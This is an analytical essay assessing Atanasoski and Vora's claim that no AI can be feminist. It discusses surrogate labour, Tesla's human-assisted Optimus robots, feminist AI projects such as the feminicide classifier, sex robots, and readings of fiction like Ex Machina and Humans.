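# Atanasoski and Vora's claim that there is no such thing as a feminist AI

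## The book, its main ideas and the claim

Neda Atanasoski and Kalindi Vora, two scholars of gender and race, claim that there is no such thing as a feminist AI. A feminist AI would be one designed, trained or governed according to feminist principles, though feminists disagree about what would qualify. Atanasoski and Vora make the claim in the title of the epilogue to their book *Surrogate Humanity* (2019), which is about robots, AI and the long history of people whose service allows others to feel free.

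Atanasoski chairs the women's and gender studies department at the University of Maryland and is associate director of education at its AI institute, according to the university's *Neda Atanasoski*. Vora is a professor at Yale, and Vora's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists the feminist theorist of science Donna Haraway among her doctoral supervisors. When the book came out, both taught at the University of California, Atanasoski at Santa Cruz and Vora at Davis. In a 2021 podcast interview, Mackereth's *Neda Atanasoski on AI, Racial Capitalism and Labour*, Atanasoski traced the project to her years in the San Francisco Bay Area, where she watched homelessness spread as technology money poured in.

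Duke University Press published the book in March 2019. Its six chapters cover factory automation after the Second World War, gig work, emotional robots, drones and autonomous weapons. The epilogue, "On Technoliberal Desire, Or Why There Is No Such Thing as a Feminist ...", takes up at most nine pages (188–196). Some of those pages are about sex robots, and the claim relies heavily on the theory in the earlier chapters. Atanasoski said in the interview that she and Vora meant the claim as a provocation.

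Scholars in several fields have received the book warmly. The publisher's page quotes thirteen journal reviews, all favourable, as expected in a publisher's selection. The first endorsement on the page is from Lisa Lowe, who co-edits the book's series and whose work Atanasoski and Vora draw on. The one reservation comes from Chad Wilson, who wrote in the *Journal of American Culture* that he wanted to hear more about the resistance to current technology that Atanasoski and Vora only glimpse at the end of each chapter.

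### Three terms

The *liberal subject* is the free, rational, self-owning individual whom liberal thought has treated as the model human since the Enlightenment. European colonisers measured people against this standard and judged that most fell short. Atanasoski describes humanity in this sense as a sliding scale on which people can rise to fully human status and others can take that status from them.

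*Racial capitalism* is the view that capitalism has always depended on ranking people by race and exploiting them accordingly. Atanasoski and Vora set out their version in a 2015 article, also called *Surrogate Humanity*. It draws on Frantz Fanon, the theorist of decolonisation, who held that in a colony wealth depends on race as well as class. They use "race" broadly, to cover a population's place in the world's division of labour as well as its ancestry or skin colour. One of their examples is Terry Gou, the head of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, who joked that he would rather have a million robots than his million workers, because managing "one million animals" gave him a headache. Atanasoski and Vora read this as a remark about race, but it is more plainly about workers, and readers who use "race" in the narrower sense will want more evidence before they agree.

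*Technoliberalism* is Atanasoski and Vora's name for the belief that technology frees humans from work and takes society beyond race and other social differences. For example, the economic theorist Jeremy Rifkin predicted in 2014 that robots, data analysis and networked devices could release hundreds of millions of people from the labour market. *Disenchanting Technoliberalism*, Schnepf's (2021) review of the book, highlights another example, the journalist Kevin Drum's promise that once robots have our jobs "we'll be free to read or write poetry". Atanasoski and Vora object that Rifkin passes over who has done the drudgery until now and how empire put them in that position.

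Atanasoski and Vora also give "technoliberalism" a second meaning. In *Why the Sex Robot Becomes the Killer Robot* (2020), they call it the "political alibi" of racial capitalism, because talk of a shared human future draws attention away from unequal work in the present. This claim about the belief's effects needs its own evidence, since showing that Rifkin and Drum hold the belief does not show that it keeps anybody poor.

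### The surrogate human effect

The theory begins with slavery. In *Scenes of Subjection* (1997), a study of slavery in the United States and its aftermath, Saidiya Hartman takes up the novelist Toni Morrison's description of enslaved people as "surrogate selves for the meditation on the problems of human freedom". Vora and Atanasoski return to the passage in their most recent essay, *AI's AURA* (2026). On this view, enslaved people did the master's work and also gave white Americans a contrast by which to understand themselves as free.

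Atanasoski and Vora turn this into a claim about where free individuals come from. In a sentence that Schnepf quotes, they write that "the liberal subject is an effect of the surrogate relation". This reverses the familiar liberal story, in which the free individual comes first and may then own slaves, hire servants or, these days, buy a robot. On their account, a man counts as independent because somebody else cooks, cleans and nurses for him, and because his society ranks that person as less than fully human. They call this the surrogate human effect.

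Part of the dependence is practical, since someone has to make the meals, and historians can document it. The rest concerns status, and here Atanasoski and Vora make the philosophical claim that nobody can become a fully human liberal subject unless someone or something else is unfree. A critic could reply that people who all cooked their own dinners might still meaningfully think of themselves as free. That would not refute the historical point that the people who wrote about freedom very often had servants.

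The 2015 article lists servants, slaves, wives and, later, industrial service workers as the hidden support of the autonomous individual. An enslaved field hand and a middle-class wife were unfree in very different ways and to very different degrees, so "unfreedom" has to be a very broad term to cover both.

Machines are the latest surrogates. In the future that technoliberals imagine, robots and AI do the dull, dirty and repetitive jobs while humans get on with being creative. Atanasoski and Vora use "surrogate" to mean more than a substitute that takes over a task. A surrogate maintains a relation between a person who receives service and the person or thing that provides it, and the recipient counts as more human as a result. A factory robot that replaces a worker can be a surrogate, and so can a technology that replaces nobody and only puts the worker out of sight.

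Atanasoski and Vora found an example of this in Alfred, an American start-up that won the technology blog TechCrunch's competition in 2014. For $99 a month, subscribers could have their groceries bought, laundry collected and rooms cleaned without being at home. People did all of these jobs, but the company advertised the service as automatic and hands-off. It called every worker "Alfred", so customers didn't have to remember a name. Atanasoski and Vora call the wish behind such products *technoliberal desire*. It is the wish for machines that sense and meet human needs while the labour behind them stays hidden.

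The theory took shape when forecasters expected machines to take low-status jobs first. Atanasoski recalled looking up her own occupation in a 2015 BBC quiz on robots and work, which rated professors very hard to replace and administrative assistants and bus drivers very easy. That ordering has not held up well, and Vora and Atanasoski acknowledge that knowledge work is becoming automatable too. They answer that when machines learn to do something, people stop counting it as the activity that needs human intelligence. They had left room for this in 2019, when they called the human "a moving target". This is a fair observation about how people talk, but it also makes the theory hard to disprove, because the theory fits the automation of cleaning and of legal research equally well.

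### An example: Tesla's Optimus

On October 10, 2024, Tesla invited investors, analysts and fans to a film studio lot near Los Angeles for its "We, Robot" event. The company's humanoid robots, called Optimus, walked among the guests, poured drinks and played rock, paper, scissors. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told the crowd that an Optimus might eventually cost $20,000 to $30,000 and that it would babysit, walk the dog, mow the lawn, get the groceries or "just be your friend".

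Musk did not mention on the webcast that people were helping run the robots. Employees elsewhere oversaw many of the interactions with guests, according to The Star's *Tesla Optimus Bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024), a Bloomberg story based on unnamed insiders. One of them said Musk had asked for the robots only about three weeks before the event, too late for the software to be ready. Tesla engineer Milan Kovac then wrote that "of course they were human assisted to some extent", as Axios reported in *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* (2024).

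The concealment was only partial. Bloomberg's sources said the robots walked without outside control, and a video apparently from the event shows a robot bartender telling a guest that a human was assisting. Vora and Atanasoski go further than the reporting when they write that human operators produced the robots' movements and replies.

Still, the surrogate relation is easy to find in the scene. The guest with the drink appears free, as does the future owner, to whom Musk was offering a life without chores. The operators did some of the work, but people who were nowhere near the party did more of it. Tesla had been hiring "Data Collection Operators" to put on motion-capture suits and virtual-reality headsets and repeat, for hours, the movements that Optimus was supposed to learn. All these workers are hidden mainly by the robot's body, because a guest meets one figure with one voice and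 naturally gives it the credit. Gene Munster, an investor who was there, said afterwards that he had been "fooled". Vora and Atanasoski see the remote control as a company's way of making a future that has not arrived look as if it has, rather than as an embarrassing slip.

The choice of chores also matters. Minding children, washing dishes and serving drinks are part of what feminist theorists call *social reproduction*, the care, housework, sex and emotional work that keeps workers and a social order going from day to day. Women, servants and immigrants have done most of this work, for little or no pay. Atanasoski and Vora argue that a humanoid robot with a tray draws on that history and leaves the division of labour unchanged.

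The example is weaker on race. Neither Bloomberg nor Axios reported who the operators were, and Tesla employees with remote controls are not obviously a racial underclass. Vora and Atanasoski base the racial part of their reading on the history of domestic service and on the fact that some of the robots danced in glass cages, which reminds them of the display of caged human performers. Readers who know that history may find the comparison apt, but it is not evidence about the people Tesla employed.

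Tesla may yet do without the operators. In October 2025 Musk said that nobody was controlling an Optimus that did kung fu at a film premiere. Two months later Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) wrote in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* that it was still unclear whether the robots relied on human help. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* that by September 2026 Tesla was building several hundred a week, but the hands broke and the AI could not generalise. Musk now aims to deliver the robots to customers in late 2027, according to Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026).

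If the robots become autonomous, the argument from hidden labour will be somewhat weaker, though people will still have worn motion-capture suits to train them. The argument about status will not change, because the owner will still have a servant. Whether having a machine as a servant does harm is a separate question, and the party in Los Angeles provides no evidence either way.

### What kind of evidence this is

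Atanasoski and Vora are cultural critics who work mostly by interpretation. They read theorists such as Hartman and Fanon, and they interpret products, from Westinghouse's "mechanical servant" to Amazon's Alexa. In the 2020 article they also interpret films and television series, including *Ex Machina* and *Westworld*. They did some interviews as well. In one of the earliest, Debbie Douglas, a curator at the MIT Museum, told them that part of her job was good public relations for robots, because people had long feared robots.

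Atanasoski and Vora take their counter-examples from art. Kelly Dobson builds machines that demand a response from people instead of obeying them. The group IOCOSE imagines drones that take selfies when they have no more wars to fight. The counter-example in the 2026 essay is Heesoo Kwon's *Leymusoom*, a digital shrine where avatars of the artist's female ancestors live together in a utopia. Vora and Atanasoski call it "AI-assisted but nonautomated".

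Interpretation is a good way to find out what people imagine. For example, close reading will show better than a questionnaire whether engineers, advertisers and screenwriters keep picturing the ideal machine as a servant. One well-documented company is also enough to prove that a business can sell human work as automation, but finding out how common the practice is requires counting cases. Finding out whether people who own such products come to think less of cleaners and carers would require asking them or running an experiment.

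Schnepf notes that every object in the book, from drones to service apps, supports the theory, and takes this as a sign of the theory's explanatory power. That may be right, but the same thing would happen if Atanasoski and Vora had picked objects that suited them, or if the theory were loose enough to fit any machine that does something for somebody. The artworks help a little, since they show that Atanasoski and Vora can recognise an exception, but artworks, unlike products, don't have to be useful to anyone. No number of cases could show that a feminist AI is impossible, because the claim also covers systems that nobody has built, so Atanasoski and Vora need an argument as well.

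## The argument against a feminist AI, and the replies

Atanasoski and Vora give their reasons partly in the book, partly in the 2020 article and partly in Atanasoski's 2021 interview. Together they make roughly this argument:

1. In AI, "intelligence" has meant whatever people thought educated white men were good at, such as chess.
2. Companies make AI within capitalist relations that need surrogates, whether people or machines.
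3. Cleaning up an AI's outputs or hiring feminist programmers changes neither the idea of intelligence nor the capitalist relations.
4. A technology that leaves both of them as they are is not feminist.
5. Therefore there is no such thing as a feminist AI.

Premise 4 is a view about what feminism requires, a question Atanasoski raised in the interview but did not settle. Much of the disagreement with people who want to build a feminist AI is about that question.

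### Intelligence and chess

Atanasoski told Mackereth that people had long treated intelligence as belonging to "white educated elite men", and that playing chess was at first the height of what an AI could do. She connected this with the liberal subject. The epilogue appears to make a similar point, since *What is Feminist AI?* (Wudel and Ehrenberg, 2025) cites page 195 for the view that the AI field understands intelligence as mostly rational and masculinist.

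The criticism is older than the book. Klein and D'Ignazio (2024), in *Data Feminism for AI*, trace feminist scholarship on AI back at least to Alison Adam's *Artificial Knowing* (1998), which challenged the assumption that AI research was universal. They also explain that the definition of intelligence should matter to feminists because Western thought has set reason against emotion, treated emotion as feminine and ranked it below reason.

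This is convincing as history. Early researchers chose chess as a test of intelligence when they could have chosen calming a toddler. But the premise describes what companies sell now less well, and Vora and Atanasoski's own 2026 essay gives counterexamples. One is the Friend pendant, a $129 necklace that listens all day and comments on the wearer's life. Its founder began by raising money for an AI "wearable mom". Vora and Atanasoski complain that such products, like voice assistants with deferential feminine voices, imitate women's care to win people's trust. This is nearly the opposite of complaining that AI has no place for women's care. Each complaint may be right about some products, but then the first premise does not describe AI in general.

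Researchers can also change their idea of intelligence. Atanasoski wondered in the interview what would happen if people thought of intelligence as a way of relating to others. Wudel and Ehrenberg want designers to value interpersonal and bodily intelligence as well as the logical kind. If that is possible, the first premise is a reason to build AI differently rather than to conclude that a feminist AI cannot exist.

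### Capitalism and correction

Atanasoski and Vora's argument depends mostly on a claim about capitalism. In a sentence that Schnepf quotes, they write that the engineering projects behind robots and AI are "predetermined by techniques of differential exploitation and dispossession within capitalism".

Klein and D'Ignazio, who want a feminist AI, accept much of this. They describe a near-total corporate "capture" of AI research, in which a few people set the agenda to maximise profit. They point to reporting that OpenAI's ChatGPT depended on workers in Kenya to screen potentially offensive responses. They also hold that racial capitalism is always gendered, because wage gaps, property laws and debt keep women and genderqueer people poor. But none of this evidence is strong enough to support the word "predetermined". OpenAI's reliance on workers in Kenya shows how one company made one product,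 and somebody else might make another product differently.

The third premise is about correction. In the interview, Atanasoski considered whether a feminist AI might be one that no longer repeats the sexist and racist remarks it learned from users and trolls, or one that a feminist programmed. She doubted that either would be enough while the programming goes on under capitalism, and said that too much of the feminist work on technology she had seen was "just corrective".

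Atanasoski's best illustration is Cherry Home, a home security system that she was studying with Nassim Parvin, then at Georgia Tech. It maps a room, recognises the people in it and alerts a relative if somebody falls or cries. Some people called it creepy, and the interviewers worried that abusive partners could use it. A corrective approach would add privacy controls and make the system recognise everybody equally well. Atanasoski objects that families rely on a machine because American social services have been gutted and they cannot find or afford carers, a problem that no change to the software would solve.

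She also said that marketing such machines as help "precludes a conversation" about public care. That claim is harder to accept without evidence. A daughter who gets an alert at three in the morning might become angrier about the lack of carers, and a feminist could reasonably want her to have both the alarm and public care.

### How much the claim covers

The claim could mean that no AI could ever be feminist or, more weakly, that correcting an AI is not enough to make it feminist.

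The epilogue's title and the word "predetermined" support the strong reading, but nearly everything else supports the weaker one. Atanasoski said in the interview that she and Vora made the claim in "a declarative mode" to provoke. The phrase "too much", applied to corrective work, leaves open the possibility that some work is not corrective. She also asked whether people and machines could shape each other in ways that disrupt capitalist relations, which suggests she had not ruled it out.

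Her general view of technology is even harder to reconcile with the strong reading, that AI is unfeminist by nature. She objected that a campaign to ban sex robots treated a technology as if it had an essence or a single function. She thinks it is more productive to ask which relations a technology encourages and which it makes difficult.

Atanasoski and Vora's 2020 article, *Why the Sex Robot Becomes the Killer Robot*, ends with the novelist Nalo Hopkinson's answer to the poet Audre Lorde. Lorde wrote that the master's tools cannot dismantle the master's house, and Hopkinson answered that in her hands the tools "build me a house of my own". Hopkinson was writing about European forms of fiction, but Atanasoski and Vora quote her with approval in an article on robots. Atanasoski's collaborator Parvin makes digital artifacts to show how humanistic values could lead to "radically different"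 technology, according to The Good Robot, a podcast on which both have appeared.

So the texts support the weaker claim, which is much less surprising. Klein and D'Ignazio would agree with it, as would many others trying to build a feminist AI. The title attracts attention because it seems to make the stronger claim.

A position in between is that no AI can be feminist while capitalism lasts. Atanasoski leans towards this view in her doubts about programming under capitalism.

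### Books, clinics and robots on Mars

If being a product of capitalism disqualifies AI from being feminist, it also disqualifies *Surrogate Humanity* and feminist health clinics, so the objection isn't specific to AI. The book cost $25.95 when Schnepf reviewed it, and the people who printed, packed and delivered it probably earned modest wages, but nobody concludes that it isn't a feminist book. A feminist health clinic buys drugs from pharmaceutical companies and pays cleaners. Some feminists also make pornography, and Danaher, in *Building better sex robots*, uses that precedent to argue for improving sex robots.

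Atanasoski and Vora could reply that an AI, unlike a book, exists on their theory to serve, and that its service makes its owner feel more fully human. They could add that a small collective can run a press but cannot train a large language model. Klein and D'Ignazio concede that only organisations with enormous amounts of data and computing power can do the early training.

This reply works well for the biggest companies' chatbots, but less well for the clinic, where people also serve other people. We call a clinic feminist because of who runs it, how it treats patients and staff, and whether women get care there that they would not get elsewhere. We could reasonably ask the same about an AI system, and the answer would usually be a matter of degree.

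The theory also seems to fit every machine. The 2020 article applies it even to an extreme case, the self-replicating robots that the mathematician John von Neumann imagined in 1949. His machine would find spare parts, assemble a copy of itself and give the copy the same instructions. Some enthusiasts want to send such robots to Mars to prepare it for settlers. The robots would displace no local people there and would need no human workers, even for repairs. Atanasoski and Vora acknowledge that nobody has lived on Mars but still read the plan as colonial, because settlers have always told stories about empty land.

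Atanasoski and Vora are right about the stories people tell about machines. But if a robot with no hidden worker and no victim confirms their theory as well as a food-delivery app does, it is hard to think of a useful machine that would not. The theory then describes how people imagine machines but doesn't help us decide whether one AI system is more feminist than another. To decide that, we would need to know who controls the system and whose work it hides, and the answers would have to be able to count either for or against it.

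### What the builders propose

Toupin (2023), in *Shaping feminist artificial intelligence*, distinguishes six meanings of "feminist AI": model, design, policy, culture, discourse and science. Atanasoski and Vora's argument is about models and products. It hardly applies to feminist AI as a discourse, to which Atanasoski herself contributes with a chapter in the 2023 collection *Feminist AI*. Johnson's (2025) review, also titled *Feminist AI*, describes the collection as ranging from digital assistants to Afrofeminist uses of data.

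Some projects do try to make models differently. The artist Caroline Sinders began the Feminist Data Set in 2017 to train a chatbot that can discuss feminism. Sinders collects the material from a feminist community and pays contributors fairly, according to Parité sciences' *What is feminist artificial intelligence?* (2024). The project therefore changes working conditions as well as what the chatbot says. Canada's International Development Research Centre supports a network that funds groups in the Global South to develop their own systems. Toupin nevertheless doubts that AI can be *fully* feminist, Parité sciences reports, because its development relies on extractive, capitalist and discriminatory processes. The word "fully" leaves room for a partly feminist AI, which Atanasoski and Vora's title does not.

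Klein and D'Ignazio have the most developed proposal. Their 2020 book *Data Feminism* set out seven principles, and the 2024 paper applies them to AI:

- examine power
- challenge power
- rethink binaries and hierarchies
- elevate emotion and embodiment
- embrace pluralism
- consider context
- make labour visible

They suggest two more, on the environment and on consent. The principle on labour directly addresses the worry about hidden workers, and they include economic power under the first principle. They call current AI systems "status quo machines" because they learn from an unequal past and favour the most probable output. They also insist that people must be free to reject AI altogether. In UC Davis' *Artificial Intelligence*, a feminist research group likewise asks whether AI could do justice work or is "irredeemable, worthy of refusal".

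Klein and D'Ignazio give an example of what a non-corrective approach could look like. American landlords use automated services that score tenants from eviction, arrest and credit records. A corrective approach would make the scores more accurate or more equal. Klein and D'Ignazio would rather have systems that help tenants find out whether a landlord evicts people unfairly or neglects repairs, which tenants currently have no good way to do. This would change the purpose of the technology and who benefits from it. It is still only an idea, and they admit that there are far too few examples of AI that works for justice.

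D'Ignazio helped make one such system. Activists across the Americas keep records of feminicide, the gender-related killing of women and girls, and they find many cases by reading the news. D'Ignazio and the activists designed a machine-learning classifier that picks out the relevant articles. The activists did not want to automate the work completely, because they thought no single definition of feminicide would fit everywhere and they saw the work as a way to honour the dead. Klein and D'Ignazio report "impressive uptake" by human rights groups around the world, though they give no figures and D'Ignazio is not a neutral judge.

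The classifier is a difficult case for Atanasoski and Vora. Nobody presents it as a substitute for the activists, who shaped it and still do the part of the work that matters most to them. It is hard to see whom it makes less human. Atanasoski and Vora could object that the computers it runs on depend on the same mines and factories as everyone else's, which is true, but the same objection applies to the activists' telephones.

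Wudel and Ehrenberg are more vulnerable. They accept the epilogue's criticism of intelligence, then set out a framework for feminist AI with a "compelling business case for investors". Some of their measures go well beyond correction, such as mapping unpaid or exploited labour in the supply chain. They also distinguish feminist AI from ordinary "responsible AI", which in their view blames a few bad actors when the problem is the structure of power. But they do not explain why investors would pay to change a structure that gives them their power. Wudel also has a commercial interest, as the head of FemAI, a Berlin start-up that certifies AI systems.

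Wudel and Ehrenberg's main example is MIRA, a diagnostic platform that trains on synthetic medical images and compares death rates, side effects and treatment results by gender, age and ethnicity. This could be very useful to patients whom medicine has neglected. But they base their account on interviews with the company's chief executive and team, and give no results. Nothing in the account suggests that patients or medical staff have any control over the company. MIRA is the kind of product that the weaker claim is about, since it may well be better than its competitors but does not change who owns the technology.

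Kubes starts from nearly the same complaint as Atanasoski. Kubes sees human-centred AI, a common response to algorithmic harm, as largely reactive and doing little about the structural causes. The proposed remedy is a Feminist AI Framework, which would make feminist analysis part of technical literacy and of science and engineering courses generally. Kubes draws on extensive classroom exercises with text-to-image generators. These exercises can show whether students learn to question what a generator produces, but not what the students will be able to do when they work under a manager, which is Atanasoski's doubt about feminist programmers. Still, programmers who have learned to ask what a product is for may sometimes refuse to build it, so the training could achieve more than Atanasoski allows.

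### Three artworks

We can partly infer what Atanasoski and Vora would accept from the works they praise. The disobedient machines in Kelly Dobson's *Machine Therapy* (2007), her doctoral project at MIT, need a response from other machines as well as from people. Atanasoski and Vora like the retired drones in IOCOSE's *Drone Selfies* (2014) because the drones' vanity produces nothing. They connect both works with an essay by the media theorist Kara Keeling, who hopes that technology can help form "uncommon, irrational, imaginative" relationships and so interrupt the normal operation of capitalist society.

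The most elaborate example is Heesoo Kwon's *Leymusoom*, an "autobiographical feminist religion" that Kwon began in 2017 and that had 150 converts by 2021. Its deity is a snake-woman from Korean shamanic tradition. Visitors to the website enter a copy of a room in San Francisco where Kwon once held a dinner, and find avatars of the guests, who agreed to let Kwon scan them. They also meet nude figures of Kwon's female relatives, living and dead. The dead relatives could not consent, which complicates the contrast Vora and Atanasoski draw between the work and technologies of capture.

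All three works have compromised origins. One came out of an elite engineering school, another borrows a military machine, and *Leymusoom* uses 3D scanning and figures that look like video-game characters. Atanasoski and Vora accept all three, so they cannot think that such an origin rules a technology out. They seem to care instead that the machines do not behave as servants.

A general rule that a feminist machine must be useless would be too strict. Klein and D'Ignazio mention AI that describes images for people who cannot see them. Such a system serves its users, but it would be strange to say that it lets blind people feel superior to anybody. The rule would exclude machines like this that help the people feminists want to help.

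Vora and Atanasoski's description of *Leymusoom* as "AI-assisted but nonautomated" suggests a better rule, under which a machine may help as long as people keep doing the part of the work they care about. The feminicide classifier satisfies this rule. Vora and Atanasoski might answer that Kwon's art is feminist and the AI in it is only a tool, but the activists can say the same about their classifier and go on using it.

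## Sex robots as the test case

A sex robot is a sex doll with sensors, a voice and some software. Companies design most of them to look like women and please their owners, and sell them mostly to men. Atanasoski and Vora's theory should therefore explain sex robots more easily than any other machine. The same features make sex robots a hard case for people who think feminists can remake AI.

### Robots that say no

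*Scripting Consenting Fictions in Sex Technology Imaginaries* (Nguyen, 2023) reports that Atanasoski and Vora's epilogue picks out fantasies that sex robots repeatedly offer to men, such as owning a woman or customising her completely. They also describe a "desire for the simulation of consent" from a thing that cannot have a will of its own. This desire is odd because people don't need a machine's permission to use it. They attribute it to the user feeling free and in charge beside someone whose wishes do not count, and compare this with slavery, the starting point of their theory.

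Nguyen applies the idea to Roxxxy, a robot that the American company TrueCompanion began promoting in 2010. Buyers could choose among several personalities, including "Frigid Farrah", who was supposed to react badly if the user touched her in a private area. When critics objected in 2017 that this invited men to act out rape, the company answered that nobody should encourage rape and called the criticism "pure conjecture", though it is hard to see what else the setting was for. Nguyen concludes that the robot's refusal was there for the user to override.

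But Danaher notes that TrueCompanion may never have made or sold a working Roxxxy, and that David Levy, who wrote *Love and Sex with Robots*, had serious doubts about it. The company's website was offline by November 2019. An advertisement is still evidence of what a company thought men wanted, but it doesn't show that any man bought the robot.

Designers can also use refusal to answer feminist criticism. Danaher reports that the maker of Samantha, a prototype from Barcelona, planned to let the robot say no to sex for this reason. The lawyer Sinziana Gutiu had objected to robots that always consent, because their users don't need to communicate, show respect or compromise. But the philosopher Robert Sparrow objects to robots that refuse, because he thinks they express disrespect for women, so designers of woman-like robots face criticism either way.

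A robot could be designed to switch itself off when it refuses, leaving the user nothing to override. This would be better than Frigid Farrah, but the owner could presumably still change the settings. Nguyen wants designers to treat consent as something that partners work out together throughout sex, and criticises phone apps that reduce it to a record made beforehand. A robot cannot be a partner in that sense, so the strong reading of Atanasoski and Vora's title looks right on consent, at least for machines that imitate people.

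### A wife in parts

In *Why the Sex Robot Becomes the Killer Robot*, Atanasoski and Vora argue that sex with a robot breaks only superficially with tradition, even though it separates sex from having children and so from the family. They start from the feminist theorists Leopoldina Fortunati and Maria Mies, who held that housework keeps capitalism going. A housewife raises the next generation of workers, and also feeds, comforts and has sex with the current worker so that he can go back to his job. Sex is therefore part of social reproduction even when nobody conceives.

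On this account, a sex robot takes over one part of the wife's work and a cleaning robot takes over another, while the household and the desires that go with it continue. The sex robot's responsiveness matters because it gives the buyer a character to choose, which an ordinary doll lacks. Samantha has "family", "romantic" and "sexy" modes. Matt McMullen, whose San Diego factory makes the RealDoll sex dolls, promised robots for people who "crave a deeper connection". Users would be able to adjust how shy, kind, naive or intellectual their robot was. He also promised that the robots would be unpredictable, but the buyer would still decide what kind of woman the robot simulated.

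The "family" mode is good evidence for Atanasoski and Vora, since a designer would have little reason to give a sex toy one without having something like a wife in mind. They are less convincing when they infer that sex robots perpetuate social norms from the claim that the robots do not challenge them. Most household objects do not challenge social norms, but that does not mean they perpetuate them. To perpetuate the norms, the robots would have to make them stronger or longer-lasting than they would otherwise be.

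If many men bought sex robots instead of marrying, women might do less unpaid work for husbands. A man who makes that choice with a robot like Samantha has left the household that Fortunati and Mies described, and he has no wife to cook for him. Atanasoski and Vora do not compare this effect with any harm the robots might do.

They do acknowledge another problem with starting from Fortunati and Mies, who assumed that people free themselves by realising that they are workers. Black feminists such as Angela Davis had already objected that "labour" was a poor category for what enslaved people did. It fits robots even less well, because a robot cannot realise anything. Atanasoski and Vora therefore turn to fiction, where robots can come to understand their situation.

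### What a conscious robot wins

In the television series *Humans* (2015), people own humanoid "synths" that clean, mind children and work in brothels. Niska, a synth in a brothel, becomes conscious. She refuses a customer whose fantasy she thinks immoral, kills him and escapes. In the second season she gives herself up for trial, but the authorities can try her only if she is a person rather than property. They test whether she can feel pain, love and sadness.

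Atanasoski and Vora object that Niska's refusal to be property can win her, at most, recognition as an individual with rights in a society that other people made, and that it leaves in place the order that put her in the brothel. They contrast her refusal with strikes, boycotts and revolutions, in which people act together. They also cite Randall Williams's reading of Fanon, in which freedom granted by the powerful leaves people open to exploitation. If Atanasoski and Vora are right, a conscious AI with legal rights would not be a feminist AI either.

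This undervalues rights. If a court recognised Niska as a person, every other conscious synth would have a case against its owner, and a brothel that could not own its workers would have to change a great deal. Other injustices would remain, as they did after the abolition of slavery, but they did not make abolition a minor reform.

In the film *Ex Machina* (2014), the billionaire Nathan invites an employee, Caleb, to his remote mansion to test whether Ava, a robot Nathan has built, can pass for human. Caleb falls in love with her and plans her escape. Ava kills Nathan, covers her metal parts with skin from robots he has discarded and leaves Caleb locked in the house. Atanasoski and Vora compare her with Frankenstein's monster, who wanted his maker to accept him. Ava does not ask for recognition, and she is more frightening because she feels nothing for a human who treated her as a person.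 Atanasoski and Vora acknowledge that her escape leaves open what kind of world should replace Nathan's.

The series *Westworld* seems to come closer to the collective revolt Atanasoski and Vora want. Robots in a Wild West theme park rebel, and one of them, Maeve, raises an army of discarded machines. But Atanasoski and Vora follow the critic Aaron Bady, who pointed out that the park's founder put the gun into a robot's hand and told her whom to shoot. Bady contrasted this with W. E. B. Du Bois's history of the American Civil War, in which enslaved people took their freedom through a mass strike.

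In *What do sex robots want?*, DeFalco finds a similar pattern in fiction. Fictional sex robots assert themselves by using things in ways nobody intended, but the stories restore the hierarchies that made the robots inferior. Screenwriters evidently have trouble imagining a machine that is neither a servant nor a killer, but designers don't have to model real robots on stories like *Westworld*.

### Stop them, improve them or reclaim them

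Kathleen Richardson, a professor of the ethics and culture of robots and AI at De Montfort University, launched the Campaign Against Sex Robots with a colleague in 2015. In *Who's Afraid of Sex Robots?*, the women's rights organisation FiLiA lists the campaign's aims, which include abolishing sex robots "in the form of women and girls". Richardson told FiLiA that the robots were still rare and contained very little technology, but that she wanted to act before they spread. She is developing a theory of robotics inspired by anti-slavery feminism, according to Nordic Model Now's *What's the problem with sex dolls?* (2020).

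Richardson's main argument begins with prostitution, which Levy had used as the model for sex with robots. She replies that buyers of sex already treat the sellers as things, and that the robots will spread this way of treating people. She expects the robots to increase the demand for paid sex rather than satisfy it.

Atanasoski's objection that the campaign gives technology a fixed essence is partly fair. Richardson accepts that people can use a technology in many ways and that some men might be gentle with their dolls, but she thinks this makes no difference because the harm is "buried in the very object itself". However, she bases this on a claim about society, that nobody would have thought of a sex robot if men had recognised women as human beings. Atanasoski and Vora believe something similar, and they too connect sex robots with slavery.

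The objection about race is stronger. In the interview with Mackereth, Atanasoski said that the campaign describes women in general as property and so appropriates the history of slavery on behalf of white women. She also noted that it singles out Japan, China and other Asian countries as the origin of sex robots. Richardson's own remarks to FiLiA support the objection. Richardson said that "nobody is introducing racist robots", because people do not need constant reminders not to dehumanise people of colour. Nguyen, by contrast, points to Mitali Thakor's research on how makers of sex robots eroticise skin.

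Atanasoski also calls the proposed ban an example of carceral feminism, which relies on police and prisons to protect women. Opponents of sex robots have other options. Gutiu, for example, rejects a total ban and would let women sue for harm. The feminists Catharine MacKinnon and Andrea Dworkin proposed the same remedy for pornography, partly because they did not trust the state to censor it.

Danaher would rather have better sex robots and, with feminist pornography as the model, proposes three kinds of change:

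- *Content:* more varied bodies and behaviour, including robots that do not look human.
- *Process:* women take part in designing and distributing the robots.
- *Context:* people use and discuss the robots in a setting that takes women's views and equality seriously.

He thinks process and context probably matter more than content. Others share the general hope. Kubes wants feminists to reclaim the field, and Rigotti (2020), in *Sex robots through feminist lenses*, wants to turn woman-like robots into a feminist technology.

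Process does not carry over easily from pornography to sex robots. The director Tristan Taormino asks her performers what they want to do and with whom, but a robot has no wishes to consult. Designers could consult the women in the company, the workers in the factory and anyone whose face or voice the robot copies. Danaher's examples are mainly founders, such as Stephanie Alys, whose company makes a flexible vibrator. Alys wants such products to help people enjoy and discover sex instead of promising to fix a problem, so her aim goes beyond correction. But Danaher's examples leave out the factory workers, and Atanasoski and Vora's theory is largely about people like them.

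Context comes closer to meeting their objection because it concerns the relations a technology encourages, which is Atanasoski's own test. She cannot consistently reject this proposal just because the object is a sex robot. She could still ask who would pay for it, and Danaher concedes that feminist pornography has remained a niche alongside the mainstream kind. He hopes the debate about sex robots is ahead of the technology, so that women can influence the industry before it becomes established.

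Content may matter more than Danaher thinks. He quotes the computer scientist Kate Devlin, who wants designers to stop treating human likeness as the goal. Charlotta Odlind, who manages Richardson's campaign, unintentionally gives a good argument for this when she says that dolls come with a name, a backstory and perhaps a sister, whereas nobody sells a vibrator by saying "he's Derek and he loves rugby". Richardson herself thinks women should throw their vibrators away, but if the harm lies in owning an imitation woman, a device that imitates nobody avoids it. If a workers' cooperative made such a device, it would be hard to say what Atanasoski and Vora still had against it.

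### Companions without bodies

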